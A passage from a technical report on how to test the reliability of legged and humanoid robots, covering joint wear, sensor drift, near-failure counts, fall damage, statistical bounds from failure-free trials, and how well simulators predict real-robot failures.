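Worn joints can also stop a robot from doing its job without making it fall. In one match, a robot preparing for a penalty kick tried to line up with the ball by taking sideways steps of about 3 centimetres. One leg moved as instructed but the other did not, so the robot walked on the spot until a person intervened. Wear was only part of the cause, because small sideways steps are inaccurate on these robots anyway. A tote carrier would need the same kind of step to line up with a conveyor.

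The team measures play by holding the robot in the air with its joints stiff and wiggling each joint by hand, while software subtracts the smallest measured angle from the largest. A 66-kilogram humanoid would need a hoist, but a plant could still make the measurement part of regular maintenance. Repeating the ramp and push tests on a worn robot is more important, because engineers need to know how much play is too much.

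Sensors need similar checks. B-Human slowly tilted its robots over the edges of their feet and found that their orientation estimates were off by up to about 4 degrees. That is more than the 3 degrees Shi and colleagues' adversary used to topple ANYmal, although a constant error is less dangerous than one that changes at the worst moments. Calibration removed most of the error B-Human found, but the sensors also drift after the robot is switched on, typically by half a degree and in one robot by 2 degrees. The drift can take between 30 minutes and two hours to reach its full size, so a short test on a freshly started robot would miss much of it.

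### Counting scuffs and shin strikes

A robot can also finish its task while hitting things. Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion*, compared two stair-climbing controllers for quadrupeds made by their company, ANYbotics. One was trained the usual way. During the other's training, a second neural network predicted how much unsafe contact lay ahead, and more time was spent on the conditions where it predicted the most. Each controller took a robot up and down the same staircase 50 times, at nearly the same speed.

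| Result | Ordinary training | New training |
|---|---|---|
| Trips completed | 49 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Trips with a shin strike | 33 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Shin strikes in total | 41 | 0 |
| Foot scuffs | 14 | 7 |

The controllers did not differ clearly in completed trips. The only failure in 50 was a robot that got stuck on the stairs, which could easily be chance. The shin strikes clearly show that the controllers behave differently. They also matter because the stair-climbing robot is designed for sites with explosive gases, where its casing has to stay intact. The scuffs are weaker evidence, because a split at least as uneven as 14 to 7 would occur about one time in five even if both controllers were equally likely to scuff.

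Counting near-failures can therefore reveal in 50 trips a difference that might take thousands of trips to show up as falls. But which method looks better depends on what testers count. In another test, Ovinnikov and colleagues had a quadruped cross a step 25 centimetres high and 40 centimetres deep, 300 times for each of three training methods. With the new training, about 11 crossings in 100 included a shin strike, compared with 29 for a rival method that concentrates on the tasks where the controller is improving fastest. However, the new training led to more foot scuffs, with 29 per 100 crossings compared with 14 for the rival.

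This probably happened because the new method's safety score penalized contact with the thighs and shins but not the feet. Training may have shifted some of the contact from the shins to the feet instead of preventing it. If the testers had counted only shin strikes, they would have seen a clear improvement and missed the increase in foot strikes. Testers should therefore decide which near-failures to count before testing begins, and include some that the training did not penalize.

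Counting contacts also involves judgement. Ovinnikov and colleagues' staff marked them by hand from video, and two people may disagree about whether a toe brushed a step. Ideally, the person counting shouldn't know which controller the robot in the video is running.

To find out whether fewer scuffs mean fewer falls, testers would need to record both on the same robots for long enough to see falls.

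### What each fall costs

One reason to count near-failures is that falls can damage the robot. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists bent joints, cracked housings and long repairs as typical results when a 35-kilogram Unitree G1 topples.

In *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made a 42-kilogram humanoid, the EngineAI PM01, fall by cutting its power, tripping it and making it slip. Unpadded robots typically suffered a catastrophic hardware failure within three falls. Housings cracked, circuit boards broke and joints jammed.

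At that rate, a proper push test is hard to afford. If a tester runs ten trials at each of five push levels, as in Monteleone and colleagues' method, and the robot falls in half of them, the test will involve 25 falls and at least eight major repairs. Each repair also leaves the robot with new parts in some joints and old ones in others, so later trials are not quite comparable with earlier ones.

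Wang and colleagues padded the robot with a material that is soft when it bends slowly but stiffens in less than a millisecond when something hits it. In a drop test with a 5-kilogram weight, a 12-millimetre layer cut the peak force by 87 percent. The padded robot still worked after more than 30 falls in a row. Simulated falls helped the team decide where to put the pads. The areas that hit the ground hardest in simulation, mainly the sides of the body and the protruding joints, matched the damaged areas on robots that had already been scrapped.

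The pads could also affect other tests, for example by trapping heat. Wang and colleagues found no noticeable rise in motor temperature after ten minutes of walking, but overheating can take longer. The loaded Go2 in Ségas and colleagues' experiment took 19 minutes to overheat. If the robot will work without pads, the tester should also check that their weight and bulk don't change its gait.

Testers can also reduce the damage by teaching the robot how to fall. Xu and colleagues trained a G1 to break a fall with its arms, roll and stand up again, starting from five recordings of people doing so. This would let testers run more trials before a repair. It helps less when the robot's arms are full, which is the most important condition to test for a tote carrier.

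### What tethers and gentle trials hide

Most laboratories hang the robot from a line to keep it from hitting the floor. Weng and colleagues attached Digit loosely to an overhead rail, so someone had to use the operator's observations and the recorded motion to judge whether it would have fallen. The answer is obvious when a robot collapses immediately, but less so when it is staggering backwards as the line goes tight, since it might have regained its balance with two more steps.

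A safety line can also help the robot without anyone noticing. In the earlier example of a ramp and a weak motor, the knee needed 105 newton-metres of torque but could supply only 96, so it folded. If the line carries a tenth of the weight, the knee needs only 94.5 newton-metres and the robot passes. A tight line also pulls a leaning robot back towards the point beneath the rail. With a force sensor in the line, the tester could identify and discard any trial in which the line took weight before the robot had clearly fallen or recovered.

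Even a slack line prevents the tester from learning where the robot would have landed, how hard it would have hit a person, whether it would have dropped its tote or whether it could have got up. When Wang and colleagues pushed their unpadded robot over, the peak pressure on the floor reached about 123 megapascals. Padding reduced it to about 72, which could still injure a person's foot.

Weng and colleagues also made their trials gentler by putting foam on both the ram and the robot to protect the robot's cameras. Foam spreads a push over a longer time and lowers its peak force, so a steel cart with the same momentum would hit harder. All 36 impacts came from the front, while Digit was stepping in place with nothing in its hands. In a factory, a cart is more likely to hit the tote carrier from the side, halfway through a stride, while it is carrying a load it has to keep level.

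## How many trials support a claim of reliability

Because falls are costly, many physical tests stop after five to fifty attempts. Ten crossings of the oil patch without a fall would be weak evidence that the tote carrier is reliable, because a robot with a 10 percent chance of falling on each crossing has a 35 percent chance of the same result.

### What a run of successes proves

Let p be the probability that the robot fails in any one trial. If the trials are independent, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. The tester finds the value of p at which a clean run would be only 5 percent likely:

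(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The 95 percent upper bound is the failure probability above which a run of n trials with no failures would be less than 5 percent likely. Beyond about 20 trials, it is close to 3/n. The last column of the table assumes that the tote carrier makes 200 trips in a shift.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on failure probability | Falls per shift at that rate |
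|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 90 |
| 10 | 26% | 52 |
| 20 | 13.9% | 28 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 12 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 6 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.6 |

The TRON 1 that crossed an oiled sheet five times out of five could therefore have a failure rate as high as 45 percent. Its failure rate could also be near zero, because the bound is only an upper limit.

The number of trials needed also depends on how much confidence the tester wants. *CORE-RL* (2026), which applies the bound to learned controllers, calculates that 45 episodes without a failure show a failure rate below 5 percent with 90 percent confidence. Reaching 95 percent confidence takes 59.

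Some engineers use fewer trials than the formula requires. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) mentions an argument that 14 clean runs can demonstrate 90 percent reliability with 90 percent confidence. The formula gives 22, so the argument probably relies on other knowledge about the product. Relying on such knowledge can be legitimate. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) shows how high prior confidence in a vehicle can reduce the failure-free testing it needs to a feasible amount. But the assessor has to justify that confidence, which is difficult for a walking controller with no track record.

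One fall in 100 trials, rather than none, raises the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the fall rate from 3.0 to 4.7 percent. The tester then needs about 57 more trials without a fall to bring the bound back down to 3 percent.

### Hours without a fall

Plant managers usually care about falls per hour. If falls happen at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of T hours without one is e^(−λT). Setting this to 0.05 gives

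λ = ln 20 / T ≈ 3/T

To show that a robot falls less than once in 10,000 hours, the tester needs about 30,000 hours without a fall. One robot working two eight-hour shifts a day, 250 days a year, would take seven and a half years to log those hours. If it fell once during the test, the requirement would rise to about 47,000 hours.

Fifty robots running 600 hours each could reach 30,000 hours in less than eight weeks. But adding up their hours treats fifty new robots as equivalent to one old one. If knee gears start to loosen after 2,000 hours, none of the fifty would get that far, and the test would miss the falls that follow. Hours logged in plants can fill this gap if the records include older robots.

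### Shared conditions, repairs and software updates

Both bounds assume independent trials, an unchanged robot and stable conditions. In real tests, the trials are often not independent. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, point out that trials may share a setup, an operator or a continuous period of operation.

Suppose the plant's floor is damp on one day in ten, and the robot falls on half its trips on those days and never on dry days. Overall, it falls on 5 percent of trips. If the tester runs one trip a day for 100 days, the chance of seeing no falls is 0.6 percent. If the tester runs all 100 trips on the same day, the chance is 90 percent. After 100 trips without a fall, the formula gives an upper bound of 3.0 percent in either case, which is below this robot's actual rate of 5 percent.

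*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even a slight correlation between failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that a record with no failures can sometimes justify less confidence than one with a few. A long run without failures may be a sign that the trials were nearly identical.

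After a software update, the existing record applies only to the old controller. Strictly, a retrained controller needs a new count, as TOCABI's mixed results on the gym mat suggest. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes ways to carry over part of the old record if the assessor can assume the update was an improvement. That assumption is risky for a neural network, since retraining can improve one behaviour and make another worse.

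Engineers may also want to restart the count after they fix the cause of a fall. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more conservative to keep the old record and assume the fix changed nothing. Suppose the robot falls on its 20th trip, engineers update the software, and 100 clean trips follow. Counting only the trips after the update gives an upper bound of 3.0 percent on the fall rate, while counting all 120 gives 3.9 percent. But if the fall had come on the 200th trip, the full record would give only 1.6 percent, so a cautious tester would calculate both bounds and use the higher one.

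Restarting the count after every fall is even worse, because almost any robot will eventually pass. A robot that falls in 3 percent of trials will complete 100 in a row after about 670 trials on average, including about 20 falls.

### A hundred pushes from the left

Even independent trials can mislead if the tester pools different conditions. In *On Safety Testing, Validation, and Characterization with Scenario-Sampling*, an early example from Ohio State University, Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2022) tested controllers for three two-legged robots in the MuJoCo simulator. One robot withstood a 40-newton push along its direction of travel, combined with a 25-newton push from the left, in all 100 trials. When the 25-newton push came from the right, the robot fell in 5 of 10 trials.

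Suppose a tester bumps a robot 100 times on its good side with no falls, and 10 times on its other side with 5 falls. Pooling these trials gives 5 falls in 110, or 4.5 percent. But if a plant's carts bump the robot equally often from each side, about 25 percent of the bumps will make it fall. The pooled rate is lower because the tester ran ten times as many trials on the good side.

A buyer would not expect a symmetrical robot to handle pushes better from one side than from the other. The researchers traced a similar asymmetry in the robot Cassie to a slight drift of less than 5 centimetres in 10 seconds. When nobody pushed it, Cassie mostly drifted left when walking at 0.2 metres per second and right at 0.4. It coped better with pushes against the drift, which came from the left at the lower speed and from the right at the higher one.

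Passing at both ends of a range doesn't guarantee success in the middle either. Under another controller, Cassie stayed up when its speed command switched between high and low slowly or very quickly, but fell at switching rates in between.

The safest remedy is a separate bound for each condition, but this takes many more trials. The earlier grid of five slopes and five friction coefficients would need 2,500 trials, with 100 per cell and no failures. Each bound could still be wrong, so to be 95 percent confident in all 25 at once, the tester needs 99.8 percent confidence in each, which takes about 5,200 trials in total.

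Weng and colleagues use a more efficient algorithm. It starts with a wide range of conditions, removes those that lead to falls, and stops after enough consecutive trials succeed in the remaining region. The zero-failure formula requires 342 consecutive successes to show a failure probability below 2 percent with 99.9 percent confidence. For one controller on the humanoid Digit, the whole search averaged 619 trials, about 116 of which ended in a fall or failed at the start.

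They consider the method feasible on hardware with suitable equipment, but that number of falls could wreck an unpadded humanoid many times over. The 2 percent is also an average across the region, so the robot could still fall nearly every time in a small part of it.

### Would another laboratory get the same answer?

Two laboratories that test the same robot will usually report slightly different averages, simply by chance. Weng, Capito and colleagues (2025), in *Rethink Repeatable Measures of Robot Performance with Statistical Query*, call a test repeatable if two laboratories that follow it will probably report exactly the same number. A statistical query is an estimate of an average score over a range of test conditions. Their method works as follows:

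- The first laboratory fixes the conditions, the scoring rule and a tolerance γ.
- Each laboratory runs trials until a statistical bound puts its average within γ of the true one, with a chosen confidence. The bound depends on how much the scores vary, so a consistent robot needs fewer trials.
- Both laboratories divide the scoring scale into the same intervals. Each reports the midpoint of the interval that contains its average.

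The width of the intervals is

α = 2γ [(1 − c) − √((1 − c)² − (1 − β))] / (1 − c)

where c is the accepted chance of missing the tolerance and β is the accepted chance that the laboratories disagree. Wide intervals make agreement easier but the result less precise. A test that always returned 0.5 would be perfectly repeatable and useless.

The researchers tested this on a Unitree G1 humanoid walking under a learned controller. In each trial, the robot stepped in place for at least three seconds, then received a random command of up to 0.3 metres per second forwards, backwards or sideways, plus a turning rate. The score ran from 0 if the robot followed the command perfectly to almost 1 if it followed it very badly. With γ at 0.04, c at 0.05 and β at 0.10, the intervals were 0.076 wide. Under the paper's guarantee, the reported score lies within 0.078 of the true value with 95 percent confidence,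 and two tests agree at least 90 percent of the time.

In simulation, the researchers ran the whole test 40 times, using four ways of choosing the commands. Every run gave 0.47 within 650 trials. They then tested the real robot twice, a week apart, with 240 trials the first time and 222 the second. Both tests gave 0.39. The agreement is encouraging, but the same team tested the same robot in the same place, so it doesn't show what a second laboratory would find.

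The guarantee is too strong as stated. The method lets the first laboratory place the interval boundaries anywhere. If the robot's true average lies on a boundary, each laboratory's estimate has a roughly even chance of falling on either side, so the laboratories will agree only about half the time.

Rounding also makes the difference between simulation and hardware hard to interpret. Weng and colleagues call it a clear discrepancy, but 0.39 and 0.47 are only about one interval apart. The unrounded averages could have been almost equal, just on either side of the boundary between two intervals.

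A tolerance of 0.078 is acceptable for speed tracking but too coarse for falls, because it cannot distinguish a 1 percent failure rate from a 5 percent one. *Repeatable and Reliable Efforts of Accelerated Risk Assessment in Robot Testing* (Capito, Castillo and Weng, 2024) had earlier applied a related method to the risk of instability after frontal pushes, using a simulated two-legged robot.

### Adding simulated trials to physical ones

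Simulated trials are cheap but may be biased, while physical trials are unbiased but scarce. A tester can combine them by repeating each physical trial in simulation and using the pairs to measure the simulator's error:

estimate = average of many simulated trials + average of (physical − simulated) over the pairs

Suppose the tote carrier succeeds in 92 percent of 1,000 simulated trips. In 50 paired trips, it succeeds 47 times in simulation and 42 times on the real floor. The simulator overstates the success rate by 10 percentage points, and subtracting this from 92 percent gives an estimated real-floor success rate of 82 percent.

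Whether the combined estimate is more precise than one from the 50 physical trips alone depends on which trips failed. If the three simulated failures were all on trips where the real robot also failed, the combined estimate is as precise as one from about 70 physical trips. If they were on three other trips, the differences between simulated and physical results vary more than the physical results do, and the tester would do better to ignore the simulator. The simulated success rate is the same in both cases, so a simulator with a plausible success rate may still not reduce the number of physical trips needed.

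Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested a version of this method, called SureSim, on a robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items. They used 60 paired trials plus hundreds of extra simulations. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, measured how closely a real quadruped followed speed commands, with 200 pairs and 400 extra simulations. Their method gives the simulator less weight when it predicts poorly. With n pairs, k extra simulations and a correlation of ρ between paired results, the variance of the estimate is

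(variance of physical results / n) × (1 − ρ² k/(k + n))

With unlimited simulation, a correlation of 0.6 would therefore save 36 percent of the physical trials, and a correlation of 0.3 only 9 percent.

| Study and robot | Correlation | Physical trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Badithela and colleagues, arm with a single-task controller | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| Same arm, general controller, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
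| Same, without the hardest position | −0.05 | None |
| Luo and colleagues, quadruped | 0.07 | Almost none |
| Same, with a learned correction | 0.62 | About 6% |

For the last row, they trained a neural network on 50 of the pairs to predict the physical result from the simulated result and the command. The formula then gives 145 pairs instead of 200, a saving of 27 percent, but this excludes the 50 training pairs. The measured variance fell by only 6 percent.

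The arm's third result suggests that a simulator may not predict the few failures of a reliable robot. Much of the correlation between simulation and reality came from the hardest starting position, which caused failures in both. With that position excluded, the arm succeeded more often and the simulator could not predict the remaining failures.

More detailed scoring may reduce the number of physical trials needed by more than simulation does. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, reports that grading each attempt by its progress, instead of as a success or failure, cut physical trials by about 45 percent in a sequential test. A walking robot might similarly be graded by how far it staggers after a push.

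Testers can also use older data. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) trains a network on results from simulators and earlier controller versions, without needing to pair them, then corrects its predictions with physical trials of the current system. This reduced the variance by up to 38.4 percent in tests on self-driving cars and robot arms. The method could reduce the testing needed after a software update, because the old trials would still be useful.

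These methods all estimate averages, so they help little with rare falls. If the tote carrier completes 100 physical trips without falling, its results do not vary, and the tester cannot measure their correlation with the simulated results. The bound on its fall rate stays at 3.0 percent however many simulated trips the tester adds. The tester could learn more from the same number of physical trials by running more of them in conditions where the simulator predicts falls, then weighting the results by importance sampling. But this saves trials only if the simulator correctly identifies the dangerous conditions.

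## Comparing simulated failures with failures of the real robot

To find out whether a simulator identifies the dangerous conditions, engineers have to run the same conditions on the real robot. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents for physical tasks, notes that researchers rarely measure whether what passes in simulation also passes on the real robot.

### Three kinds of prediction

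A simulator might predict which of two controllers is better, how often each fails, or which conditions cause failures and what goes wrong. Its predictions can be accurate for one of these but not another, so each needs its own measure.

For ranking, researchers often use Spearman's rank correlation:

r = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of controllers and d is the difference between a controller's simulated and real ranks. An r of 1 means the rankings are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and values near 0 mean they are unrelated. If two rankings of five controllers differ only in the order of two neighbours, Σd² is 2 and r is 0.9.

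Engineers can compare failure rates by subtracting the real rate from the simulated one, in percentage points. For individual conditions, they can use a table showing where the simulation matched the real outcome and where it didn't. For example, they might test the tote carrier under 100 combinations of floor, slope and load, running each combination once in simulation and once on hardware.

| | Fails on hardware | Succeeds on hardware | Total |
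|---|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Succeeds in simulation | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 23 | 77 | 100 |

Precision is the share of simulated failures that also happen on hardware, here 15 of 20, or 75 percent. Recall is the share of real failures that also occurred in simulation, here 15 of 23, or 65 percent. Recall matters more for safety, because each real failure that did not appear in simulation is a fall nobody expected.

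Simulation gave the wrong result for 13 of the 100 conditions, with five false alarms and eight misses. Because the false alarms offset most of the misses, the simulated failure rate of 20 percent is only 3 points below the real rate of 23 percent.

Even in a hit, the simulation can predict the wrong cause. If it predicted a slip in five of the 15 hits but the robot's knee folded instead, it predicted both the failure and its cause in only 10 of the 23 real failures, or 43 percent. Some disagreement is due to chance. In a condition where the robot falls half the time, even a perfect simulator would disagree with a single hardware run half the time.

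In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026) compared simulated and real failures of the LeoRover, a small wheeled robot that steers by camera. They used an optimizer to place patches of noise in the camera images, then tested some of the patches on the real robot. Precision was 95 percent and recall 67 percent, so nearly all the simulated failures also occurred on the real robot, but simulation missed a third of the real failures. Walking may be harder to predict because it depends much more on contact forces.

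### Choosing between similar controllers

A learned controller's score rises during training and then fluctuates around a plateau. Engineers can save copies anywhere on the plateau and often choose one by trying several on the robot. Khor and Weng (2025), in *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, tested whether engineers could make this choice in simulation for a Unitree G1 humanoid. They trained a walking controller twice in the Isaac Gym simulator, from different random starts, and saved copies during training.

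The researchers compared 13 copies while the real G1 stepped in place. Five other copies had to cross foam pads, baseballs and frisbees. The test simulator, MuJoCo, contained none of these objects, so the researchers applied forces of up to 20 newtons to the simulated ankles and feet instead.

Khor and Weng ranked the copies by two scores. The performance score covers the torso's tilt and rotation, joint angles and speeds, and whether the robot stays up. The stability score covers only the torso's tilt and rotation. They then compared four ways of predicting the real ranking: the score from training, the score in MuJoCo, the score in MuJoCo against a trained adversary like Shi and colleagues', and their own worst-case estimate.

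The worst-case estimate starts from the states the robot visits in simulation and gives more weight to the bad ones. If q(s) is the share of time the robot spends in state s, and r(s) is the score there, the method chooses new shares w(s) to

minimize Σ w(s) r(s)

subject to Σ w(s) = 1, w(s) ≥ 0 and Σ w(s)²/q(s) − 1 ≤ k

where k limits how far the new shares can move from the old ones. When k is small, the result is simply the average score minus √k times its standard deviation. Suppose controller A averages 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.20, and controller B averages 0.88 with a standard deviation of 0.05. With k at 0.25, their worst-case scores are 0.80 and about 0.86, so B moves ahead. In effect, the method penalizes inconsistency.

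The table shows the rank correlation between each prediction and the real robot's results.

| Prediction | Stepping in place, performance score (13 copies) | Obstacles, performance score (5 copies) | Obstacles, stability score (5 copies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training score | Negative | – | – |
| MuJoCo with an adversary | Below 0.25 | – | – |
| Ordinary MuJoCo | Below 0.25 | – | −0.3 |
| MuJoCo with forces on the feet | – | 1.0 | −0.3 |
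| Worst case, from ordinary MuJoCo | Up to 0.55 | – | 0.3 |
| Worst case, from MuJoCo with forces | – | 1.0 | Up to 0.9 |

Choosing the copy with the best training score would have been no better than choosing at random. The worst-case estimate did better, but the evidence for it is weak. With 13 copies, a correlation as far from zero as 0.55 would arise by chance about one time in 20. The 0.55 was also the best result among several values of k, and Khor and Weng could identify that value only after testing the robot. With five copies, unrelated rankings produce a correlation of −0.3 or lower about a third of the time.

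They also offer a proof that the worst-case estimate ranks controllers at least as well as the plain average. One step assumes that the new weights always reduce the variance of the score, but they can increase it when falls are rare. If the weights raise the share of failures from 5 to 20 percent, the variance more than triples, from 0.0475 to 0.16. The method may still be useful, but it is not guaranteed to rank controllers as well as the plain average does.

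The last two columns of the table matter most to a buyer. For the same five copies on the same obstacles, MuJoCo with forces on the feet matched the real ranking by performance exactly, but its ranking by stability had a slight negative correlation with the real one. Whether a simulator ranks controllers correctly therefore depends on which score is used. A plant manager would want to compare falls, which neither score counts.

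### When ranking is easier

In some studies, simulators rank controllers for robot arms much better. *RoboWorld* (2026) simulated the tests with a neural network that generates video of what the robot would see. The resulting ranking of eight controllers had a rank correlation of 0.97 with a leaderboard of real-world tests. *DREAM* (2026) used a simulated copy of the workspace, which ranked three controllers in the same order as tests on the real robot for both tasks, although success rates were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points lower in simulation.

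One likely reason is that those controllers differed more from one another than copies saved from the same training run. *AnyRank* (2026) describes a comparison of seven controllers in which advance tests correlated well with real performance overall, but one controller was an outlier. Without it, the advance tests were of little use for ranking the other six. In the paper's other experiments, correlations between simulated and real results ranged from −0.55 to almost 1.

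Agreement between simulation and hardware is also weaker evidence when few controllers are tested. *LocoManiLab* (2026) tested three controllers on a humanoid that opened a fridge, carried a cup and handled boxes at a conveyor. Simulation and hardware agreed on the overall order, but three controllers have only six possible orders, so a random guess would be right one time in six. The agreement broke down for individual tasks. Two controllers did equally well with the conveyor on hardware but not in simulation. A plant that needs a robot for one job should therefore ask for results on that job.

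### Perfect scores in simulation, falls on real stairs

Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiking in the Wild*, found large differences between failure rates in simulation and on a real Unitree G1. They trained two controllers that use a depth camera to sense the ground, one with a penalty for placing a foot near an edge and one without. They tested each with 1,000 simulated robots and with ten hardware trials per terrain.

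| Terrain | Edge penalty in training | Simulated success | Share of foot supported in simulation | Hardware successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs, going up | Yes | 100% | 0.77 | 10 of 10 |
| Stairs, going up | No | 100% | 0.68 | 8 of 10 |
| Stairs, going down | Yes | 99.95% | 0.67 | 10 of 10 |
| Stairs, going down | No | 99.82% | 0.50 | 6 of 10 |
| Gap | Yes | 100% | 0.84 | 8 of 10 |
| Gap | No | 99.94% | 0.21 | 3 of 10 |

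The difference between 10 and 8 successes going upstairs could easily be chance. Across all three terrains, though, the controllers succeeded in 28 and 17 of 30 trials, a difference that chance would produce only about once in 500 times. Simulated success rates showed almost none of this difference. The largest error was on the gap terrain, where the controller without the edge penalty succeeded 99.94 percent of the time in simulation but in only 3 of 10 trials on hardware. Even with so few trials, its real success rate is unlikely to be above 65 percent, so simulation probably overstated it by about 35 points or more.

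Zhu and colleagues blame the simulator's simplified contact physics. Training rewards a robot for saving effort, so it takes short steps that often land on the nearest edge. A simulated foot can stand there safely, but a real one may slip off. The simulation therefore omitted a failure mode, in addition to giving an inaccurate failure rate. A robot carrying totes could slip in the same way at the edge of a loading dock.

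The robot used a specialized controller for stairs on hardware but a general one in simulation, so part of the difference on stairs may come from the controllers. The gap seems to be a fairer comparison, since the researchers kept the general controller for their other walking tests.

On every terrain in the table, the controller that placed less of the foot on solid ground in simulation did worse on hardware. But this measure of support did not predict success from one terrain to another. The controller with the edge penalty had more support on the gap than going downstairs, yet it failed twice on the gap and never on the stairs. Engineers could use a measure like this to choose between controllers on one terrain, but not to set a single safe value for all terrains.

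### Tuning the simulator to the robot

Engineers can try to correct a simulator with data from the real robot. Sending the same commands to both and comparing their movements moment by moment works poorly for walking, because tiny differences at the start soon put the simulated and real robots at different points in their stride.

In *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching*, Dao and Fern (2026) compare robot and simulation data without regard to when each value occurred. They record joint angles, joint speeds and controller outputs on the robot, then do the same in simulation. For each joint, they sort the real and simulated values from smallest to largest and average the differences between matching entries. An optimizer minimizes this average by adjusting small neural networks that add torque to the simulated joints. They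 then continue training the controller in the corrected simulator.

The method worked on a real Unitree Go2 with less than five minutes of data. The researchers trained the quadruped to walk on its hind legs, and in simulation it barely drifted. The real robot drifted 1.2 metres forwards when it walked sideways in one direction for four seconds, but only 0.2 metres after tuning and retraining. In another test, a spring tied to one leg made the robot fail when told to walk sideways in one direction at 1 metre per second. The retrained controller succeeded at that speed, even though the data contained successful examples only at lower speeds.

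The same approach failed on the humanoid Digit. The real robot fell backwards every time it was commanded to walk backwards, so the researchers could not record any valid backward walking. The optimizer found no correction that made the simulated robot fall in the same way. Controllers retrained in the tuned simulator failed as the original had.

Dao and Fern argue that adding the falls to the data would not solve the problem. A robot that has lost its balance can fall in many ways, and its controller reacts erratically because its training included few such states. The optimizer could also match the data by making the simulated robot fall as often as the real one but for an unrelated reason.

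Tuning can therefore correct a movement that the robot completes badly, but it helps much less with one the robot can't do at all, which is where engineers most need an accurate simulator.

### Simulators learned from recordings

A learned simulator replaces the physics equations with a neural network that predicts the robot's next state from its recent states and commands. The network then takes its own predictions as input, so small errors can build up.

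*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examined the Robotic World Model, a published learned simulator for the ANYmal D quadruped. The audit used no hardware. It compared the learned simulator with a model of the robot that Singh built in MuJoCo, so the falls it treats as real occurred in another simulator.

Singh rebuilt the learned simulator using the published recording, which contains 200 seconds of walking and no falls. Controllers trained in three rebuilt versions fell in at most 0.2 percent of episodes inside the learned simulators, but in every episode in MuJoCo. When Singh gave these simulators the robot's true movements leading up to each fall, they predicted the fall within 0.2 seconds in 0 to 12 percent of cases. The published version missed all eight falls of a controller trained in it.

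A larger data set produced the opposite error. Singh trained new simulators on 6 million steps of MuJoCo data and ran the original researchers' controller in them. The controller had fallen in one of 80 episodes in MuJoCo, but in 39 percent of episodes in the most accurate new simulator. That simulator predicted the robot's movements better than the published one up to 100 steps (two seconds) ahead.

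A simulator's accuracy on ordinary walking was thus a poor guide to its usefulness. Singh also made 18 copies of the published simulator and trained each briefly on MuJoCo data. All 18 became more accurate over short spans, but 13 no longer produced controllers that walked properly. A better check was to take a controller known to walk well, run it in each simulator, and see whether it still walked well. A plant that trained a simulator on logs of successful trips could run the same check, but this would reveal only false alarms. To find misses, the plant would also need a controller known to fall.

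*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven learned simulators that generate video on object-handling tasks. The reference for the main results was again a conventional simulator. The researchers also had 400 trials of a real G1 sweeping up trash and collecting clothes, but they used these only to compare types and stages of failure.

- **Type of failure.** The robot either attempted the wrong thing or attempted the right thing and botched it. The learned simulators' failure frequencies were off by an average of 16 to 34 percentage points. Running the reference simulator a second time changed them by about 6.
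- **Stage of failure.** A robot might fail while grasping an object, carrying it or putting it down. The best simulator for ranking controllers by success had a correlation of 0.60 with the reference, but only 0.05 for where they failed. Two runs of the reference correlated at 0.94 and 0.90.
- **Failure boundary.** The researchers found 60 pairs of similar scenes in which a small change sharply lowered the reference success rate. In 95 percent of comparisons, the learned simulators understated the change.

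In one boundary test, turning a bottle by 20 degrees lowered the real robot's success rate from 100 percent to zero. Four of the seven learned simulators predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of 20 percentage points.

The 95 percent figure is less serious than it sounds, because the researchers chose pairs with large changes, which almost any inaccurate simulator will understate. The errors in direction are more informative. Even the best simulator for each kind of change identified the worse scene in only 59 to 76 percent of cases. A learned simulator may therefore help a buyer choose between controllers but mislead an engineer about what to fix.

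### Do trends transfer when thresholds do not?

Engineers often say that simulation gets trends right even when it gets exact limits wrong, and Kim, for example, expects this of ROBOGATE's failure boundaries. On this view, a simulator might give the wrong value for how slippery a floor must be before the tote carrier falls, but it will correctly show that slippery floors cause falls.

The claim is plausible for friction, because any simulator that limits the sideways force on a foot will produce more slips as the limit falls. An error in the limit only changes the friction level at which slipping starts. The TOCABI tests are also consistent with the claim. The domain-randomized controllers fell on soft ground in simulation and on a real gym mat, although the simulated ground was not a model of the mat.

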